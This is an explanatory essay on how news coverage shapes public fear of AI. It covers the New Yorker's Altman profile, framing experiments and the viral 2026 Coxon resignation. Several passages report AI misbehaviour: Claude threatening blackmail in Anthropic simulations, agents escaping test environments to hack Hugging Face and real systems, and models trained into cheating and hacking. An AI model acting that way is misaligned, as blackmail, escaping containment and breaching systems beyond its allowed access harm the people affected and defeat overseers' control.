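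Publishers have their own reasons both to favour and to oppose AI. The technology threatens journalists' jobs and their employers' income, which may be one reason stories about media are among the more negative. But some publishers also earn money from AI developers. In WNYC Studios' *Sam Altman’s Trust Issues at OpenAI*, David Remnick, the editor of *The New Yorker*, pointed out that the magazine's owner, Condé Nast, has a deal with OpenAI. He added that many publishers fear AI companies will take their articles anyway and pay nothing.

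OpenAI has also bought a media outlet, the technology talk show TBPN. The contract lets TBPN choose its guests and topics, but thezvi doubted this independence would last, partly because the show would report to Chris Lehane, the OpenAI executive who complained after the attack about the consequences of some ideas about AI.

### The New Yorker's profile of Altman

The article at the centre of this dispute, Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz's profile of Altman, was unusual. It focused on his dismissal by OpenAI's board in November 2023 for not being "consistently candid". The board took him back within days, and Farrow and Marantz wanted to find out what it had known.

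Their evidence included about 70 pages of messages and other material on Altman's conduct that Ilya Sutskever had compiled while he was OpenAI's chief scientist and a member of its board. The reporters also obtained more than 200 pages of notes that Dario Amodei took while he worked at OpenAI, according to Tech Brew, a technology newsletter. They spoke to Altman more than a dozen times, Farrow told Remnick.

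Both men now run companies that compete with OpenAI, so they have an interest in damaging Altman. But they wrote these documents while they still worked for him, which makes the documents better evidence than anything they might say about him today, although the documents give only the two men's side of events.

The central allegation is that Altman habitually deceives people. One of Sutskever's memos lists "Lying" as the first item in a pattern of behaviour. Farrow and Marantz write that they found no single decisive piece of evidence, but argue that many smaller incidents, such as Altman offering the same job to two people, matter when added together. An allegation based on a pattern is hard to refute, because Altman could explain away any one incident without answering the rest, and hard to prove, because a hostile colleague can assemble a suspicious pattern from almost anyone's career.

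In 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured to a team working on how to control AI far more capable than people. Four people who worked on the team or closely with it said it received between 1% and 2%. Researchers believed the company was keeping its better hardware for profitable work, which OpenAI disputes. The company dissolved the team in 2024.

Amodei's notes describe a quarrel over another safeguard. OpenAI's charter committed it to stop competing with a rival that came close to building safe, human-level AI first, and to help that rival instead. During negotiations over Microsoft's investment in 2019, Amodei found a provision that would let Microsoft block a merger with such a rival. By his account, Altman denied that the provision existed, so Amodei read it aloud and eventually made another colleague confirm to Altman that it was there. Altman told the reporters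 that he didn't remember this.

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, reportedly proposed making money by playing world powers, including China and Russia, against one another, an idea employees called the "countries plan". According to PC Gamer's *OpenAI reportedly kicked around an 'insane' plan to pit world leaders*, OpenAI called this account "ridiculous" and said that people had only discussed ideas for encouraging cooperation between countries. Former employees and documents from the time support the reporters' version, in which executives dropped the plan after staff talked of resigning.

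Farrow and Marantz also investigated claims that would have hurt Altman far more. Rivals had been spreading lurid stories about his private life. Farrow spent months looking into them and found no evidence, and the profile reports that they appear to be untrue. This suggests that the article was not designed only to make readers hate Altman.

The allegations concern whether Altman told the truth and whether OpenAI kept its promises. Hardly any of this is about what AI systems can do. The danger of AI comes up mainly as the reason his honesty matters, and some of the most frightening language in the profile is Altman's own. In a 2015 blog post that the reporters quote, he wrote that a superhuman machine might wipe out humanity while pursuing some other goal. When taz's *Investigativjournalist über Sam Altman* asked Farrow about the word "incendiary", he replied that Altman had built his company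 on apocalyptic rhetoric. The profile did, however, bring that rhetoric to new readers.

How frightening the profile is therefore depends on what a reader already believes. Readers who think talk of extinction is nonsense will find a story about a slippery executive and a badly run company, while those who expect AI to decide the fate of humanity will learn that one of the people in charge of it may not be trustworthy. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) quoted a passage from the profile about board members who had reached that conclusion.

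### Reporting, alarm and opinion

Alarmist coverage makes a danger look larger or more certain than the evidence warrants, and a journalist can produce it without writing anything false. The part of the profile that could most easily be called alarmist is a short exchange about "existential safety". When the reporters asked to interview OpenAI researchers working on it, a company representative replied, "That's not, like, a thing." A reader could easily conclude that OpenAI had given up research on keeping AI under control.

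An OpenAI employee who posts as roon objected that the company's alignment team, which works on making AI behave as intended, still exists and is one of its largest research programmes. thezvi had some sympathy for the representative, because "existential safety" isn't a standard term. In his view, the quotation exaggerates a real weakness, which is that most of the team's work improves present-day systems and falls well short of a serious plan for controlling far more capable ones.

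Elsewhere the profile shows signs of careful reporting. The reporters attribute their claims, print denials beside the accusations and admit that no single piece of evidence is decisive. Readers can therefore see which allegations rest on documents and which on somebody's memory, although this doesn't guarantee that every allegation is true.

Opinion writers, by contrast, try to persuade readers of a conclusion. Marcus's *Sam Altman, unconstrained by the truth* uses the same profile as the basis for a political argument. He imagines a future OpenAI model that could enable a massive biological or cyber attack, and asks whether anyone would want Altman to decide alone whether to release it. The reporting doesn't establish that such a model exists, but his argument doesn't require it to, because he is arguing that outsiders should be able to review the decision if it ever has to be made. Readers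 can fairly criticise the quality of his argument, but not his failure to include Altman's side of every incident.

Most people who heard about the profile probably never read all of it, and the shorter reports about it were less careful. PC Gamer's headline compared OpenAI's plan to the work of a video-game villain, although the article included the company's denial. IBTimes UK put three accusations in its headline, *OpenAI Insiders Claim Sam Altman is Lying, Manipulative, and Untrustworthy*. Semafor's four-paragraph report, published the same day as the profile, included no response from Altman or OpenAI. Farrow, who spent more than a year on the story, told Remnick that he had come away "not thinking of Sam Altman as a villain".

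## Whether coverage changes what people believe and feel about AI

In several recent experiments, reading about the dangers of AI made people somewhat more pessimistic about it, at least for the next few minutes. The results also suggest that the content of a warning matters more than whether its wording makes AI sound human, and that the most frightening claims are not the ones that make people want to act. It is much less certain whether the effect lasts or explains any of the rise in concern that pollsters recorded.

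Most research on attitudes to AI can't show whether coverage changes what people believe or feel, because few studies test how a text affects its readers. Biały, Elliot and Meckin (2025), in *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*, reviewed 251 studies and found that nearly 60% relied on surveys, while 12.4% used survey experiments. Other researchers infer the effect from the coverage itself. Samuel, Khanna and colleagues (2025) analysed nearly 70,000 headlines to examine how alarmist language in the news contributes to negative views of AI. Counting headlines can establish that such language is common, but not that it changed readers' views, since they may have skipped the articles, disbelieved them or forgotten them.

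### Four ways coverage could matter

Agenda-setting is the idea that the more coverage a subject gets, the more important people think it is. *Framing artificial intelligence in Chilean digital press* cites more than 500 studies in which topics in the news became more important to the public, to varying degrees. The theory predicts that after a month of heavy coverage, more people will call AI an important issue, even if the coverage was favorable and nobody's opinion of the technology changed. AI's importance to voters jumped in September 2026, shortly after a resignation post went viral, which is the kind of change the theory predicts.

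Framing theory holds that readers form opinions by giving extra weight to whatever aspect of a subject a text makes prominent, so an article about AI and layoffs should leave readers gloomier than one about AI and cancer scans would. Researchers distinguish equivalence framing, in which two texts word the same information differently, from emphasis framing, in which they select different facts. "The treatment saves 40 of 50 patients" and "10 of 50 patients will die" are an example of equivalence framing. The distinction matters for judging journalists, because a reader who changes his mind over wording alone has arguably made a mistake.

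Cultivation theory describes a slower effect. George Gerbner, who developed it by studying American television, argued that people who watch a lot of violent drama gradually come to see the world as more dangerous than it is. Films are the obvious equivalent for AI. *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* (2020) cites a survey in which 58% of respondents got information about AI from films, television and social media, and a 2016 poll in which only 19% had seen none of a list of AI films that included *The Terminator*. If films have this effect, fear should build up over years and be greatest among the heaviest viewers. This doesn't fit the polls well, because concern jumped 14 points in a single year and then stopped rising. But films might help to explain why so many people greeted ChatGPT with worry, since they already knew stories about dangerous machines.

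The social amplification of risk is a broader framework that describes how a danger comes to seem larger or smaller as journalists, officials, campaigners and friends pass on news of it. *The guarded engagement loop* applies it to AI and describes news media as "amplification stations" that transmit, interpret and magnify signs of risk. The framework also covers the protests and lawsuits that follow, which make further news. It predicts that public reactions can go well beyond what technical estimates of the risk would justify.

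Testing that prediction requires a technical estimate of the risk, and experts don't agree on one for extinction. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) cites a 2023 survey that asked AI researchers how likely AI is to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. The median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%, so some researchers must have given far higher figures than most. While experts dispute the size of the risk, nobody can work out how far the press has exaggerated it, although Samuel and colleagues call public fear of AI disproportionate to the technology's actual potential.

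### What happens when people read a warning

Brauner, Glawe and Ziefle (2026), in *Media Framing Moderates Risk-Benefit Perceptions and Value Tradeoffs in Human-Robot Collaboration*, compared good and bad news about collaborative robots, which work alongside people in factories. They recruited 1,151 German adults to match the country's working population in age and gender, and gave each one of six short mock newspaper articles. The articles covered jobs, safety and workers' autonomy, with one positive and one negative article on each topic. The positive article on safety reported that severe injuries could fall by 30%, and the negative one reported that they could rise by 30%.

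Readers' ratings of the positive and negative articles differed by 59% on a scale from reassuring to frightening, but their opinions of the robots differed much less. On scales from 0 to 100, readers of the positive articles rated the robots' safety at 61.4 on average, compared with 55.8 among readers of the negative ones. The averages were 64.8 and 62.8 for benefits, and 60.0 and 56.8 for overall value. These differences are about 0.3, 0.1 and 0.2 standard deviations, which psychologists usually consider small.

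The experiment had no neutral article, so it isn't clear whether the bad news alarmed people or the good news reassured them. The articles also made opposite factual claims. A worker who thinks less of a robot after reading that it could raise severe injuries by 30% is responding sensibly to what he takes to be evidence. The experiment therefore tests the effect of good and bad news, including the factual claims, and shows little about the effect of presenting the same facts more negatively.

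Brauner and colleagues also conclude that, after bad news, a high perceived risk becomes a "dealbreaker" that benefits can't make up for. This is doubtful because the paper labels the safety averages "perceived risks", although the individual answers show that higher figures mean greater safety. If the scale ran the same way in the rest of the analysis, as the appendix suggests, the result suggests the opposite, that benefits counted for more among people who thought the robots unsafe.

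Some critics worry less about bad news than about language that makes software sound like a person. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, tested whether such language affects what people think of AI. They gave Americans seven or eight pages of articles explaining either language models (the technology behind chatbots) or the systems that recommend films and products. Where one version of the text about language models said that nobody fully understands "how they think and make the decisions they do", the other said "the mechanisms behind them". This comparison included 718 readers, after the researchers excluded people who did badly on a reading test.

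The wording made almost no difference. The evidence favoured no effect on 12 of 13 measures, including who is responsible for harm and whether AI is good for society, and was inconclusive on the remaining one. Hou and colleagues used Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit an effect with how well they fit no effect, so their null result is more informative than a failure to detect an effect. They acknowledge that years of exposure to such language could have effects that don't show up in one sitting.

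Another 97 people read what the researchers called the Doomsday packet. It contained extracts from a paper on catastrophic AI risks, a *New York Times* article about the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton leaving Google and warning of danger, and Anthropic's account of simulations in which Claude threatened to blackmail an executive. Readers' average rating of AI's impact on society fell from 2.25 to 1.85 on a five-point scale, where lower is worse. Confidence in safety testing fell from 2.17 to 1.85. Worry about losing control of AI fell slightly, from 3.21 to 3.07, but the researchers classed this result as inconclusive.

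The pages about machines escaping control probably didn't leave readers calmer about it. Hou and colleagues asked different questions before and after the reading. The first set included whether people might rely on AI too much, and the second included whether they might be unable to turn it off, which is harder to agree with. Among readers of the neutral packets, agreement fell by an average of 0.54 points. Compared with them, the Doomsday readers ended up about 0.4 points more worried. By the same comparison, the other two effects were about half a point each, because readers of the neutral packets had become slightly more favourable to AI. Half a point is an eighth of the scale's range, so several pages of nothing but warnings changed readers' views noticeably but not drastically.

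Nate Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which argues that advanced AI could kill everyone, and he co-wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In March 2026 he gave a 13-minute talk on the book at Harvard, then discussed it for about 35 minutes with Greg Kestin, a physicist there, who raised counterarguments. Kestin and Soares surveyed the audience before and after the event. Among the 89 people who answered both surveys, the average estimate of the probability of extinction or permanent loss of power rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, though 61% of them didn't change their answer.

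The average rose by 12 points among people who had previously heard only a little about these arguments, and by 3 points among those who had heard a great deal. Among the ten self-described experts it fell by 4 points, though only two of them changed their answers. If newcomers generally shift the most, the first warnings someone reads about AI will affect them more than later ones. That would fit the trend in public concern, which rose sharply when AI first filled the news and then levelled off. However, the study is weak evidence because it had no comparison group, one of its two researchers was the speaker, and some people may have felt pressure to agree with him.

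### Whether extinction distracts from present harms

Some critics of extinction warnings make an agenda-setting argument. Public attention is limited, they reason, so stories about superhuman machines will draw it away from biased software, fake videos and other harms that AI already causes. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants saw five headlines and opening passages about either existential risk, present harms or AI's benefits, while a control group saw none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that the groups would read different content in a similar style.

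Headlines about existential risk made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe. On a five-point scale, ratings rose by 0.28 points in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The third experiment also used a ten-point scale, on which ratings rose by 0.31 points, but this increase was no longer statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing 69 preregistered hypotheses. With that many tests, a few will look significant by chance.

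Reading about existential risk didn't consistently reduce worry about present harms. In the first experiment, people who read about existential risk rated AI as more capable of causing present harms, by 0.18 points. In the second, the same kind of headlines lowered the rated impact of present harms by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. This is the critics' best evidence, but it narrowly missed statistical significance after correction, and the larger third experiment found a small rise that could easily be due to chance. People rated present harms as more likely than existential ones whichever headlines they had read.

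The survey experiments are good evidence that reading about extinction doesn't make people stop caring about biased software. But people can worry about both, while parliaments have limited time and research funders have limited money. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly treats the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals but leaves the effects on institutions open. A survey experiment wouldn't detect, for example, that a committee had less time for hiring software because it spent its only hearing of the year on extinction.

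None of these experiments shows that a text leaves people anxious. Brauner and colleagues asked whether the article was frightening, and a reader can say yes while feeling calm. Hou and colleagues asked for opinions. Hoes and Gilardi included feelings towards AI among their 19 outcomes, but their main analysis concerns what AI could cause, how likely that is, and how much it would matter. The evidence is therefore about risk perception within a single session. It is still unknown whether an article leaves readers worried a month later or makes them hostile towards a particular executive.

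### When fear leads to action

A fear appeal is a message that tries to change people's behaviour by frightening them, like a photograph of a diseased lung on a cigarette packet. According to protection motivation theory, people who see one judge how bad the threat is and how likely it is to affect them. They also judge whether some response would work and whether they could carry it out. In Kim Witte's later extended parallel process model, people who think a threat is serious but see no way to cope with it try to control their fear instead of the danger, for instance by avoiding the subject or deciding that the warning is exaggerated.

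Smokers who see the photograph can try to quit, but it is much less obvious what an ordinary reader should do about superhuman AI. On this account, warnings of extinction should raise people's estimates of the risk without prompting much action. Warnings about everyday harms should prompt more action, because readers can see something to do about them.

Tests of campaign messages broadly fit this prediction. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) describes a test with 1,063 respondents in which messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise people, and existential risk did worst in every demographic group. It suggests several reasons, including that people avoid thinking about death and that extinction has no clear connection to their lives. Social Change Lab got a similar result in a British trial, summarised in *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*. The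 lab randomly assigned 3,467 adults to read about different harms from AI and then measured their willingness to act. Extinction was the least mobilising, scoring 14 out of 100. The essay adds that PauseAI, which campaigns against AI extinction risk, drew about 300 people to its biggest protest yet in London in February 2026.

People may fail to act on the risk of extinction simply because they don't think it will happen, rather than out of avoidance. Hoes and Gilardi's participants did rate existential risks as less likely than present harms. But most American voters who told The Argument's pollsters that AI would probably cause extinction still left it out of their top two issues, which disbelief can't easily explain. A better test would take people who are equally convinced of the danger and vary only whether the message offers them something useful to do.

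Research on anxiety about AI at work and in education also has mixed results. *AI anxiety and AI learning intention among Chinese university students* describes some studies in which more anxious people learned less and were less willing to use the technology, and others in which anxiety accompanied a stronger motivation to learn among people who felt capable or could see a way to cope. Protection motivation theory predicts roughly this pattern. The paper's own data come from a single point in time, so they can't show that anxiety caused anyone to study harder.

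### From one reader to a national shift

Even a real effect on readers may barely change national opinion. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an alarming article moves 10 in every 100 readers into the group who are more concerned than excited about AI. If 30% of adults read it and a fifth of the effect remains months later, the lasting national shift would be 10 × 0.3 × 0.2, or 0.6 percentage points. Pew's measure of concern rose by 15 points between 2021 and 2026, so the article would account for 4% of the rise.

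The table varies the same invented numbers.

| Invented case | Effect on those exposed | Share of adults exposed | Share of effect that persists | National shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One widely read article | 10 points | 30% | 20% | 0.6 points |
| One story that nearly everyone hears | 10 points | 90% | 20% | 1.8 points |
| A year of coverage that keeps reminding people | 10 points | 90% | 80% | 7.2 points |

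The assumed effect of 10 points is probably generous for one article. At the Harvard event, the share of people who put the risk at 40% or more rose eight points, from 57% to 65%, after an hour in person with the author. The assumption that 30% of adults read an article is even more generous. The share of the effect that persists is the hardest to estimate. *Framing artificial intelligence in Chilean digital press* cites a review of longitudinal studies in which the effects of news framing lasted beyond the first exposure, but that doesn't show how much of an effect on views of AI would remain after six months.

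The effects of separate articles don't simply add up, so multiplying the first row by 25 doesn't show that 25 articles could produce the whole rise. The most persuadable readers would change their minds early, later articles would reach many of the same people, and reassuring articles would move some of them back. But repetition can also strengthen the effect, because a new warning may arrive before the last one has faded. In the third row, steady coverage produces almost half of the 15 points. So a single article almost certainly didn't cause the national rise in concern, but a year of warnings could have caused a good part of it. The experiments come much closer to testing the effect of a single article than the effect of steady coverage.

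A shift of 0.6 points would be invisible in a normal poll. It would still be more than 1.5 million American adults.

### Other explanations for the rise in concern

People may be more worried about AI because it is doing more harm. The Independent's *Anxiety about implications of AI is rapidly in the US* (2026) summarises a Stanford University report in which documented AI incidents had tripled since the launch of ChatGPT in 2022. The effect of these incidents is difficult to separate from the effect of coverage, since most people hear about incidents from the news, and an incident that no journalist reports is less likely to be counted. Journalists added to the fear only if their coverage worried people more than a plain account of the same events would have.

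People could also start worrying about their jobs without media coverage, for example because their employer has replaced half their team with software. But in the Annenberg Public Policy Center's survey from February and March 2026, 50% of employed Democrats were worried about losing their job or some of their hours to AI, compared with 32% of employed Republicans. Differences in their jobs might explain part of that gap, and politics, or what people read and watch, probably explains some of the rest.

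Personal use of AI is a weaker explanation because it seems to reassure people, if it has any effect. Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen (2025) surveyed 1,330 American adults in May 2024 for *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* and found that concern was related to experience with tools such as ChatGPT and to general trust in science. They had expected users to be less concerned, partly because earlier German research found that people who knew more about AI saw lower risks and more benefits. *Equal Provision, Unequal Benefit* found that, across 27 European countries, workers with more exposure to AI felt slightly less threatened by it. But exposure explained only 0.2% of the variation between people, and the relationship was no longer statistically significant once the analysis accounted for the grouping of workers by country.

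*Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative* reports that Americans' views of AI science and scientists didn't improve between 2024 and 2025, even though more of them started using AI. Either using AI reassures people only slightly, or something else offset the effect.

Worry about AI may also lead people to read more news about it. *Attitudes towards AI counseling* cites a finding that people who pay more attention to content about AI see greater economic risks in it, and treats this as a sign of the media's influence. But people who already fear for their jobs have reason to read about AI and jobs. A third factor could also produce the correlation. Hedrih (2026), in *Most Americans don't fear an AI apocalypse, according to new research*, describes a study in which people who were lonelier or more neurotic (more prone to negative emotions) had less favourable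 views of AI's large-scale impact. Such people might also read more bad news of every kind, so their reading and their pessimism could be correlated without either causing the other.

The Harvard audience was already worried about AI before Soares spoke. The median attendee put the probability of extinction or permanent loss of power at about 50%, and 93% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of American voters in a 2023 poll. People who choose to attend an event about a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* are not typical of the public. The audience's average estimate rose from 50.5% before the event to 56.9% after it. A researcher who surveyed them only afterward might have attributed the full 56.9% to the event.

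*Public perceptions of AI science and scientists* (2025) found that media exposure and political ideology were much better at predicting what Americans thought of climate science, or of science in general, than what they thought of AI. If alarming outlets made people fearful, or fearful people sought out alarming outlets, media habits ought to predict views of AI fairly well, so the finding counts against the idea that a few alarmist outlets are responsible for most of the fear. Coverage as a whole could still have a large effect, because if almost every outlet runs similar stories about AI, their audiences will end up with similar views.

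Researchers could learn more by asking the same people every few months what they have read about AI and how they feel about it, to see which changes first. Better still, they could pay a randomly chosen group to follow AI news for six months and compare them with people who kept their usual news habits.

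## How a single post or essay spreads alarm

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic because AI developers were "gambling with our lives". Five days later the announcement had 169 million views, according to *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026). A story is viral when it reaches most of its audience because earlier readers share it and ranking software promotes it, whether the story is true, false or a mixture.

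View counts make the audience look larger than it is. X counts a view when a post appears on someone's screen, so one person can add several views, and many views come from people who scroll past without reading. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) refers to "over 100 million accounts" as though every view came from a different person who agreed with Coxon.

### Two kinds of cascade

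People judge how likely something is partly by how easily they can think of examples. The economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein developed the idea of an availability cascade, in which each repetition of a warning makes the danger easier to recall and so seem more likely, which leads more people to repeat the warning. Lichtenberg points out that repetition can amplify a true warning as readily as a false one. People may also copy a belief because so many others seem to hold it, so a claim repeated by ten thousand people may reflect the judgement of only the first few.

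A preference cascade begins with views that people already hold but keep to themselves. Suppose ten engineers at a company all privately think its work could end in catastrophe. The first will say so whatever the others do, the second will speak once one colleague has, the third once two have, and so on up to the tenth, who waits for nine. When the first engineer speaks, all ten end up speaking. Now suppose a second company is the same except that its second engineer waits for two colleagues instead of one. There, the first engineer speaks and nobody follows. An outsider would see unanimous alarm at one company and a lone dissenter at the other, although opinion inside them is almost identical.

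Availability cascades and preference cascades look the same in public, because in both many people suddenly start voicing the same view. To tell them apart, researchers would have to ask the same people anonymously, before and after, how likely they think the danger is. Those private estimates rise in an availability cascade but stay roughly the same in a preference cascade, while more people state them openly. Old emails and earlier anonymous surveys could also show that people held the view before it was popular.

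People can also raise their estimates of the risk because they have learned something. Someone who hears for the first time that AI agents hacked a company has good reason to worry more. To isolate the effect of repetition, researchers would need to compare people who know the same facts but have heard them a different number of times. They could also check whether estimates fall when the coverage stops but the facts stay the same.

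### The Coxon resignation, day by day

Two days before Coxon resigned, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that he feared nobody was prepared for what would happen if machine intelligence kept growing rapidly. The Polish broadcaster RMF24 reported in *„Igrają z naszym życiem”. Matematyk bije na alarm ws. sztucznej inteligencji* that he called for a coordinated slowdown. On 8 September, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow.

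Coxon published his seven posts that evening. He had worked for three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic on pretraining, the stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities. He wrote that the people who build AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the end of the decade". Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon’s Media Tour Has Begun* reported that he had given *The Wall Street Journal* an exclusive beforehand. TMZ's *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Jacob Coxon Explains Why He Exposed A.I. Fears* (2026), drawing on his CNN interview, reported that he had first planned simply to quit but decided that his resignation should serve some purpose.

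Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right. He put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10% and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, added that more senior employees are generally more concerned. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quoted all three men the next morning. The replies probably strengthened the story considerably, because readers could dismiss Coxon as a disgruntled former employee, but Hubinger still worked at the company and led research on alignment.

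By Wednesday the post had more than 115 million views. Coxon told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had been at Anthropic for four months and left two months before his shares would have vested, though he still held equity in OpenAI. He also said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors, but he worried that the pressure to race would eventually force it to. That day he spoke to Anderson Cooper on CNN and Bret Baier on Fox News, and somebody created a Wikipedia article about him. The Daily Wire complained that a "random guy" had appeared on nearly every television station as an expert.

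Forlini (2026) reports in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030* that the count passed 150 million on Thursday. The singer Sheryl Crow had urged her Instagram followers to take Coxon seriously. Science and Culture still gave the figure as over 25 million on Friday, which shows how quickly the numbers in such stories go out of date.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay of about 3,800 words early on Saturday, calling on the industry to improve AI more slowly. "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him," he told Cooper in an interview that aired the same weekend, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Tells CNN's Anderson Cooper He Fears AI*. He refused to give a probability of extinction, because a single number makes the outcome sound like "a roll of the dice" when it depends on what companies and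 governments choose to do. He said the risk is very low if they choose well and could be higher than Hubinger's figure if they choose badly. He could still have given viewers a rough overall estimate by saying how likely he thinks they are to choose badly.

In the same month, the data analyst David Shor reported the jump in AI's importance to voters. Coverage continued into October, and on the 5th Jon Stewart told Coxon on *The Daily Show* that he was "dumbstruck", as RadarOnline's *'This Is More Sobering Than I Imagined'* (2026) reported.

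### How the message changed as it spread

Coxon's most quoted sentence is about what AI developers believe. Hubinger and Marks supported it within hours, which is good evidence that some senior people at Anthropic hold this belief. Many people who repeated the sentence did not distinguish between developers holding the belief and the belief being correct.

| Who | How they put it | What changed |
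|---|---|---|
| Coxon | The people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade | |
| TMZ | Coxon believes it could, without regulation | The belief became his, with a condition attached |
| Headline on Forlini's article | A former researcher claims AI could kill everyone by 2030 | The subject became AI, instead of what its builders believe |
| A friend who messaged Forlini | "the impending AI apocalypse" | A possibility became an approaching event |

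Coxon seems to share his colleagues' fear, so the first two changes are small. The last is large, because he had told CNN that present-day AI does not threaten civilisation and that he was frightened by how fast it was improving.

Hubinger's estimate also changed as it was repeated. He wrote "within the next decade", which runs to September 2036, but paddo's summary changed this to "this decade". If the risk were spread evenly over ten years, a 10% chance by 2036 would mean only about a 4% chance by the end of 2030. The Free Press Journal's *Meet Jacob Coxon* made the estimate milder by reporting it as the risk without stronger regulation or a coordinated slowdown. The post that Axios quoted contains no such condition.

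Amodei also softened Coxon's criticism. According to Mint's *'World has to work together...'*, he told CNN that Coxon "wasn't calling out to us" and was criticising the speed of the whole industry. But Coxon had named OpenAI and Anthropic in the first post and written, "Neither company is acting responsibly." Amodei said that Coxon had also called Anthropic the most responsible company in the field. Both statements can be true, since the most responsible company can still fall short, but viewers who heard only Amodei's version would have missed the accusation.

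Readers can add a lot to a short text and draw very different lessons from it. Under a critical blog post about the episode, one commenter expected extinction without warning, perhaps within minutes, another asked whether someone could just unplug AI, and a third concluded that the companies wanted regulation to keep out smaller rivals.

An older story about Facebook was far more distorted. In 2017 Mike Lewis and colleagues at Facebook's AI laboratory published *Deal or No Deal?*, a paper about chatbots that bargained over books, hats and balls. The researchers trained the bots on conversations between people, then had them practise against each other. The practice rewarded good deals but not good English, so when both bots kept learning, their messages drifted into strings such as "balls have zero to me to me to me". Because the researchers wanted bots that could negotiate with people, they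 stopped one of the two from changing during practice, which kept the other close to ordinary language.

Weeks later, news outlets around the world reported that Facebook had shut down an AI after it invented its own language, and some wrote that engineers had done so in a panic. Dhruv Batra, one of the researchers, called this coverage irresponsible and explained that changing the settings of an experiment is not the same as shutting down an AI. Anyone who read only the headlines would reasonably have concluded that machines had begun to conspire and that their makers had barely stopped them. The AI did produce odd messages, but they were not part of a secret plan, and there was no emergency.

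Most of the distortion in 2017 came from the reports, which attributed a frightening motive to an ordinary adjustment. In 2026 the original post was already frightening, and most outlets quoted it correctly. Alarmed readers had usually understood Coxon's fear, even if they took the danger to be more immediate or more certain than he did.

### Why this post and not an earlier one

Coxon attributed his reach to timing, citing a series of incidents over the summer in which AI systems broke into real computers. OpenAI and Anthropic announced, about a week apart, that their models had broken out of testing environments, PBS reported. In OpenAI's case, according to RMF24, thousands of agents (programs that use a model to carry out a task step by step) secretly hacked the AI company Hugging Face despite having no internet access, coordinating on a discussion forum they had also hacked.

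"Broken out" suits OpenAI's case better than Anthropic's. Anthropic's staff had mistakenly left cybersecurity tests connected to the internet, and its Claude models broke into real systems from there, according to The Free Press Journal. Anthropic disclosed a fourth such incident the week Coxon resigned. Amodei gave CNN a rather mundane explanation for this kind of behaviour, saying developers had accidentally trained models in settings that encouraged cheating and hacking.

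The incidents gave the public an example of AI doing something that would be a crime if a person did it, as Forlini noted. Earlier resignations came with no such example. When Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024 and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", his post drew 6.1 million views. Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic in February 2026 warning that "the world is in peril", and reached about 1 million in two days. Lichtenberg's article gives both figures. Coxon reached more than a hundred times Sharma's audience in less time.

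A recent scare was not enough to make a warning go viral, though this comparison makes the incidents look decisive. In July, after the OpenAI escape, more than 1,100 employees of AI developers signed an open letter asking the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI. The signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist and founders of Anthropic, yet Lichtenberg found no reaction to the letter on the scale of the one to Coxon's warning. Pachocki's essay also came after the incidents, and he is far more senior than Coxon.

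In February 2026, months before the incidents, Matt Shumer's essay *Something Big Is Happening* drew tens of millions of views on X. Shumer, who runs a small AI company, wrote that he had handed over most of his technical work to new models that could write and test software with little help. He compared the moment to February 2020, when most people had not grasped how serious Covid-19 would become, and warned that what was happening to programmers would soon happen to people in law, finance, medicine and other professions.

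Shumer's experience was real but limited to programming. His claim that the same would happen in other professions was a forecast, and less certain, because a computer can test whether a program works much more easily than whether legal advice is sound. He also cited measurements by METR, a group that evaluates AI, of how long a task models can complete without help. He left out that models complete tasks of that length about half the time, and that the tasks are mostly software tasks. A reader could easily conclude that AI was already dependable at any job of that length.

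Unlike Coxon, Shumer told ordinary readers what to do. He advised them to practise with the best AI tools every day and build up savings. Research on fear appeals suggests this advice would have made his warning more likely to prompt action. Shumer also had a commercial interest in people using AI, though he may have believed everything he wrote. His essay and Sharma's resignation came in the same month but had very different audiences, so the public mood can't fully explain either.

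Lichtenberg puts more weight on the backlash against data centres, which grew into majority opposition in February and March. This would help explain why politicians were ready to listen in September. It explains less about belief in extinction, since many people worry about data centres because of their electricity bills.

Some conservative critics suspected an organised campaign. In *Who's Orchestrating The AI-Hysteria Campaign?*, Welborn (2026) shared with HotAir's readers an Issues & Insights editorial, which argued that such a sudden panic could not be organic because there are no accidents in public relations. Townhall's *The Story Behind the Resignation of an Anthropic AI Researcher* (2026) reported that three well-known advocates of AI regulation reposted Coxon within 15 minutes, and that in 2022 he had received a $20,000 scholarship from a foundation whose founder also funds such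 advocacy. When Baier asked him on Fox News whether he had worked with any third parties, Coxon answered, "Not at all."

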